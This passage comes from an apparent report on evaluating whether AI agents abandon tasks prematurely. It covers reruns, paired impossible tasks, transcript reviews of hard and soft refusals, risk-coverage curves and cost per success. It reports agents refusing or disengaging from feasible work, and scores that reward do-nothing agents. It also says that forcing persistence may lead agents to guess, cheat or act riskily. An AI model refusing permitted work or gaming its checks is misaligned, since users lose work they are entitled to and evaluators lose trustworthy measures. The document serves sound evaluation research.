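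A test may also have no tasks at the difficulty where an agent starts to give up. Sun and colleagues found that 8 of their 25 benchmarks had a gap covering at least 10% of the difficulty range. In SWE-bench-Mini, a set of 50 coding tasks, the widest gap covers about 15%. Sun and colleagues also prove that if a model improves only within such a gap, repeated testing cannot reliably detect the improvement, no matter how many times the test is run. The same reasoning applies to an agent that gets worse.

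### Selection inside a stratum

Tasks in the same stratum still differ in difficulty. Suppose 20 of the 40 hard tasks have a 35% chance of success and the other 20 have a 5% chance, for an average of 20%. If the agent declines the harder half, its expected success rate per assigned task falls from 20% to 17.5%.

However, if users stop assigning the harder half, success in the hard stratum rises to 35% and the standardised rate rises with it. A shift to easier tasks within one of Anthropic's tiers causes the same problem. Narrower strata would reduce the problem but leave fewer tasks in each and so widen the intervals. Giving both releases the same tasks avoids the problem, but this is usually possible only in a test.

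### Giving up or inability

An agent may have a low success rate on hard tasks because it gave up or because it couldn't do them. Reading the logs helps to separate early stops from other failures. Kwa and colleagues classified samples of failed runs by two older models and found that GPT-4 had abandoned the task prematurely in 8 of 31, and o1 in 16 of 32. But o1 solved more tasks than GPT-4, so its failures came from harder ones. The counts don't show whether o1 was more likely than GPT-4 to quit early on tasks of equal difficulty. That comparison would require separate counts for each difficulty level.

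Even then, a count of early stops doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded if it had continued. In the earlier example, the new release stopped on 24 of its 40 hard tasks. If it would have solved 40% of those by continuing, as the old release did with hard tasks in general, it would have solved about ten more and raised its success rate on hard tasks from 20% to about 44%. If it had lost the ability to do them, continuing would only have wasted time and money. The stratified table is the same in both cases, so an evaluator would have to run the abandoned tasks again to tell which is true.

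## Other tests for giving up, and scores that do not reward it

To find out whether an agent could have finished the tasks it abandoned, an evaluator can run them again and make it harder for the agent to stop.

### Running abandoned tasks again

The evaluator can disallow abstention, raise the budget, or tell the agent to continue. Each change should be tested in a separate rerun, because a combined rerun can't show which change mattered. A larger budget, for instance, helps only if the agent was running low on budget when it stopped.

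The comparison also needs a rerun with nothing changed. Results vary by chance, so an agent will usually finish a few of its abandoned tasks on a second try.

Suppose an agent gave up on 40 tasks, and it finishes 4 of them in a plain rerun and 14 when told to continue. A second try alone would produce about 4 of those 14 successes, so the instruction accounts for about 10.

The chance of luck producing a gap this large depends on which tasks the agent solved in each rerun. If the 14 include all 4 from the plain rerun, the agent solved ten tasks only with the instruction and none only without it. Luck alone would produce a split that lopsided about 0.2% of the time. If the two sets don't overlap, the agent solved 14 tasks only with the instruction and 4 only without it, and the figure rises to about 3%. The instruction therefore probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The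 difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval that could be as wide as 6 to 44.

The agent could evidently solve at least 14 of the tasks, and it may also have been able to solve some of the other 26. If it has a 30% chance of solving a task, it will fail a single attempt 70% of the time and five attempts in a row 17% of the time.

The result also doesn't prove that the agent should have continued. If the other 26 attempts ended in wrong results, continuing was worthwhile overall only if the harm from a wrong result is less than 14/26, or about 54%, of the value of a finished task. An agent that couldn't tell which 14 attempts would succeed might reasonably have stopped on all 40.

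The evaluator should also give the instruction on tasks that the agent originally completed but got wrong. If success rises by 25 points there too, the instruction improves the agent's work in general. The wording also matters, because "a solution exists" rules out an impossible task, while "keep working until the budget runs out" adds no information about the task.

Forcing an agent to keep trying can cause harm, because it may guess, cheat or take a risky action. The evaluator should therefore use a sandbox, leave out forbidden tasks and read the logs of the new successes.

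Giving the abandoned tasks to someone else is safer for the agent's records but less conclusive. If a person finishes a task, the task is feasible, but the agent may still be unable to do it. A better comparison is a model with a similar success rate on the tasks both agents attempt, though the two may have different strengths. The best comparison is the same model trained with a different reward, as in the logic-puzzle experiment.

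### Adding impossible near-twins

An agent that never stops has no abandoned tasks to rerun, so reruns can't detect agents that carry on too long. Paired tasks, like those in AgentAbstain, catch both faults, because an agent that always quits or never quits scores zero. An evaluator can make a pair by copying a feasible task and changing one detail to make the copy impossible, such as deleting a file the work depends on.

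The agent should have to do some of the work to discover the changed detail. Otherwise it could pass by looking for suspicious wording in the request. It should also get each twin in a separate session so it can't compare them.

Suppose an old release stops on 30 of 50 impossible tasks and 5 of their 50 feasible twins, and a new release stops on 40 of the impossible tasks and 15 of the feasible ones. The new release stops on ten more tasks of each kind, so it has become more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds apart. A score based on the impossible tasks alone would still rise from 60% to 80%.

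Paired tasks take a lot of work to write because someone has to check that one is solvable and the other isn't. The evaluator should also publish the two error rates separately so that users can weight them by how often they assign impossible tasks.

### Effort and stopping time

An agent that gives up on hard tasks may also spend less effort on them. To check for this, an evaluator can plot the number of actions per run against task difficulty, as graded before the run, with separate lines for successes and failures. If successful runs take 10 actions on easy tasks and 40 on hard ones, but failed runs on hard tasks end after a median of 6, the agent is probably stopping early.

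*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports the opposite pattern on GAIA, which has three difficulty levels. The easiest tasks take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on the harder tasks, which the paper calls a "try harder" strategy. This is some evidence against giving up, though an agent stuck in a loop would also take many actions.

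Evaluators can also plot the share of runs still in progress after each tenth of the budget, counting successful runs separately. If that share drops sharply after the first tenth on hard tasks, they can read the logs of the runs that stopped then.

These comparisons should use the same *harness*, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on 100 everyday tasks in five harnesses. Models made 59% more tool calls in Claude Code than their own average across harnesses, but their pass rate there was about two points lower than in the other four. An evaluator comparing an agent in Claude Code with one in another harness could mistake the extra tool calls for greater persistence.

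### Reading the transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, each attempted 71 tasks ten times. In each task, the model had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The institute anonymised the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5.

Staff first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. They then searched the transcripts for key phrases and had another model, GPT-4.1, check individual messages from a smaller sample. They distinguished two kinds of stop:

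- In a *hard refusal*, the model refuses to do the task.
- In an *eventual soft refusal*, it makes an attempt and then disengages, for example by calling the task impossible, asking the user for help or summarising its progress without doing anything more.

Hard refusals were common in two models. A stock apology appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and 31% of B5's contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. The models probably refused more because of the tasks' subject than because of their difficulty, so an evaluator should count these refusals separately from giving up.

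A search for short runs would also have missed B4's refusals. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, which would look persistent by length alone, but 95% of the model's messages in those were refusals. It typically entered the refusal in the tool for submitting the flag, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

To look for soft refusals, the institute scanned transcripts from ten unsolved tasks. Between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 claimed that the task was impossible as given, asked for more information or told the user what to do. This share of messages doesn't measure how many attempts the models abandoned. The models may also have been right that they couldn't solve the tasks. The newest model from each developer, A4 and B5, almost never sent such messages.

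The transcripts also suggest that a forced rerun with no new successes doesn't prove that the agent can't solve more tasks, because telling an agent to continue doesn't guarantee that it will do any work. Whenever a model replied without using a tool, the institute's software automatically told it to proceed, but fewer than 75% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 included a tool call. The institute didn't test whether different prompts would have helped, and says it is unclear whether the models could have solved more tasks.

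Scanning 90 transcripts cost the institute about £30 for each statement it looked for. Its staff only spot-checked the results and acknowledge that the manual review needed a stricter procedure. A random sample gives a more reliable estimate of how common a behaviour is. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen early stops and judge 30 of them to be giving up, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 22% to 40%.

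### Risk–coverage curves

These tests take time, so day-to-day evaluation still depends on scores. Accuracy among attempted tasks is much more informative if an evaluator calculates it at several levels of coverage. To draw a *risk–coverage curve*, the evaluator ranks an agent's results from most to least confident, then calculates the *risk*, the share of accepted results that are wrong, at each level of coverage. Risk usually rises as the evaluator accepts less confident results.

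The table shows two hypothetical agents, C and D, that each attempt 100 tasks.

| Results accepted, most confident first | C's errors | C's risk | D's errors | D's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 3 | 7.5% |
| 60 | 7 | 11.7% | 10 | 16.7% |
| 80 | 17 | 21.3% | 24 | 30% |
| 100 | 32 | 32% | 42 | 42% |

A single point on the curve can mislead. If D's developer publishes only the first row and C's developer only the last, D appears to make no errors and C appears to be wrong a third of the time. But C solves 68 of the 100 tasks and D only 58, and C has fewer errors whenever the evaluator accepts 60 results or more.

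The risk of an agent that always abstains can't be plotted, because it is zero errors divided by zero results. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* therefore treats this risk as undefined.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. For the five rows in the table, the average risk is about 15.5% for C and 19.2% for D.

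One problem with the area is that it mixes how often an agent is right with how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence carried no information, the risk would be the same at every level of coverage, and the area would equal the overall error rate. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses a second model to estimate how likely an agent is to be right. Its area was 0.149 on a customer-service test with an error rate of 22.8%, and 0.179 on a test with deliberately corrupted tool calls and an error rate of 45.8%. The area was lower, and therefore better, on the first test, but ranking by confidence helped much more on the second, where it cut the area by 61% compared with random abstention, against 35% on the first. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Gu and Hopkins proposed further measures in 2023 to separate the two qualities.

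The area also gives weight to levels of coverage that nobody would use. For example, the risk at 5% coverage doesn't matter to a company that needs an agent to handle most of its work. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage as well as the area.

Abandoned tasks also produce no result to rank. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) warns that giving invalid answers an artificial confidence score could distort the curve, and it reports overall accuracy separately. If an agent abandons 40 of 100 tasks, full coverage on a curve drawn from the other 60 would mean just those 60 tasks. The evaluator should measure coverage against all 100 tasks, so the curve ends at 60%.

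Reporting the number of finished tasks next to the risk shows what the user lost through abstention. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested withholding the least confident 10% of an agent's results. With Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, a test that uses simulated phone apps, accuracy on the remaining results rose from 80.5% to 89.2%. The user still received about 80.3 correct results per 100 tasks, down from 80.5. This abstention was worthwhile because almost all the withheld results were wrong. Withholding 10% at random would have left accuracy unchanged and lost the user about eight correct results.

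### Cost per success

Cost per success, the average cost of a run divided by the success rate, can reverse a ranking by average cost per run. A hypothetical agent that costs $0.40 a run and succeeds 20% of the time costs $2.00 per success. GPT-6 Astra cost nearly three times as much per run in ShellBench, at $1.10, but it succeeded 62.5% of the time, so each success cost less, at $1.76.

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
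|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical cheap agent | 20% | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 | $1.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | $0.83 | $1.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 | $0.31 |

Sol is clearly the better value here. Koc and colleagues point out that 100 runs with Astra cost about $91 more than 100 with Sol and produce about one more success. These estimates use list prices for tokens and leave out the cost of grading.

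Cost per success doesn't measure how much it costs to finish a hard task by retrying. If Astra had a 62.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts 94.7% of the time. It did so only 75.1% of the time, because it almost always completes some tasks and almost never completes others. The evaluator should therefore calculate cost per success separately for each difficulty stratum.

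The measure also leaves out what a failure costs the user. If each failed run takes $2 worth of someone's time to discover, the cheap agent's cost per success rises from $2.00 to $10.00, because it fails four times for every success. Astra's rises from $1.76 to $2.96.

An agent's score also depends on how the grader defines success. In one ShellBench task, the agent had to choose a restaurant and name the files that supported its choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs but passed in only 152. Most of the other runs failed because the agent left out a required source. Many users would have been satisfied with the answers in those runs.

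One advantage of ShellBench's strict grading is that an agent can't always look safe by doing nothing. One safety criterion requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that never mentions the pickup fails. But this means the safety score partly measures completeness. The share of runs that failed a safety criterion was 11.1 percentage points higher for Gemini 4 Carbon than for Astra, but only 6.8 points higher among runs in which the agents left any files.

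### Redirects, retries and hand-offs

Dividing redirects by finished tasks still rewards an agent for giving up. In the hundred-task example, A needed 132 redirects to finish 66 tasks, or 2 per finished task. B quit every hard task and needed 12 redirects to finish 54, or 0.22 per finished task. The evaluator should publish both totals instead of the ratio. Users can then see that A finished 12 more tasks with 120 more redirects, and decide whether finishing a hard task is worth ten redirects.

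Each task also needs an identifier that stays the same when the user tries again or hands the task to someone else. Suppose an agent refuses a task at a cost of 10 cents, a stronger agent does part of it for $6, and a person finishes it in 20 minutes. An evaluator who looks at each session separately sees only a cheap refusal and a partial result. With the identifier, the evaluator can see that the task took $6.10 and 20 minutes of a person's time. The evaluator should also set a deadline, perhaps a week, after which an unfinished task counts as not completed.

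Linking sessions raises privacy concerns because it requires keeping records of what each user asked for. It will also produce errors, since two similar requests may be different tasks and a retry of the same task may be worded differently.

Automatic hand-offs between models make it unclear what a score measures. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, the provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three tasks. Claude Code would normally have passed the flagged requests to an older Claude model, but the benchmark's set-up prevented this, so the runs ended. According to the paper, the testing company Vals AI publishes one score for the whole system a user gets, which includes the substitute model's work, and another for the named model alone, which counts handed-off tasks as failures. *Accelerate Bench* releases every run, including failed and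 replaced ones, so others can check the count.

### Credit for justified stops and a price for errors

Success per assigned task gives an agent no credit for giving up when it should. Suppose again that the 28 hard tasks that A failed in the hundred-task example were impossible. It would then be fairer to compare the agents on two separate rates: the share of feasible tasks they finished and the share of impossible tasks they stopped on. A finished 92% of the 72 feasible tasks and B finished 75%, but B stopped on all 28 impossible tasks and A on none. If stopping on an impossible task counts as right, B was right on 82 of the 100 tasks and A on 66. To calculate these rates, someone who hasn't seen the agents' results has to decide which tasks are impossible, and reviewers may disagree.

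A score that penalizes wrong results also needs to state how large the penalty is. In the original example, where all 100 tasks are feasible, A leads B only if the penalty for a wrong result is less than about 43% of the value of a finished task. If the evaluator publishes this break-even penalty, users can compare it with the harm a wrong result would do them, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose one penalty for everybody.

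### How Princeton's reliability measures treat stopping

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes 12 measures of how consistent, robust, predictable and safe an agent is. None of them scores the decision to abstain, and several favour an agent that stops every time.

One measure is outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on a share *p* of repeated attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task, and its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an agent is perfectly consistent if it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that quits a task every time therefore scores 1. If it starts solving the task 60% of the time, its score falls to 0.04. On the tracker, the least accurate of the 15 agents has 16.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 71.1% accuracy has an outcome consistency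 of 0.71.

The predictability score has a similar weakness. After each run, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that confidence and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that quits and reports zero confidence gets a perfect 1, while one that tries, succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence gets 0.79.

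The safety measures don't count a refusal as a violation when policy requires it, but they also give a perfect score to an agent that never acts.

Fault robustness comes closest to a test for giving up. The researchers make some tool calls fail, for example with a time-out, and divide the agent's accuracy with these faults by its normal accuracy. An agent that abandons tasks after a time-out will score lower. Most recent models score close to the maximum, so they seem to recover from these faults. But the ratio doesn't distinguish an agent that stops from one that carries on and gets the task wrong, and tasks that the agent always abandons don't affect it.

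The researchers designed the measures to be independent of accuracy, and both the paper and the tracker report accuracy alongside them. Readers need the accuracy figures because an agent that predictably does very little could also score high on reliability.

The paper also plots how accuracy changes as an evaluator discards the least confident runs. On GAIA, confidence was modestly useful for choosing which runs to discard for most models. On τ-bench, discarding by confidence was no better than discarding at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 benefited modestly. Because the agents gave their confidence after finishing, even a good score wouldn't show that they could tell in advance when to stop.

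### A minimum set of numbers to publish

Most of the numbers below come from a complete log. The paired tasks and forced reruns take extra work, but a random sample is enough if the evaluator reports its size and a confidence interval.

1. **Outcomes by difficulty:** the number of assigned tasks in each stratum, divided into successes, wrong results, abstentions, early failures and excluded runs.
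2. **Success per assigned task:** the overall and standardised rates, with excluded runs counted as failures, next to the score of a do-nothing agent.
3. **Stops on feasible and impossible tasks:** the share of each on which the agent stopped, preferably from paired tasks.
4. **Reruns of abandoned tasks:** how many the agent solved in a plain rerun and how many when told to continue.
5. **Cost and human help:** cost per success in each stratum, and total redirects next to total finished tasks, with retries and hand-offs linked to the original task.
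6. **Price of an error:** the penalty behind any combined score, and the penalty at which the ranking of the agents would change.
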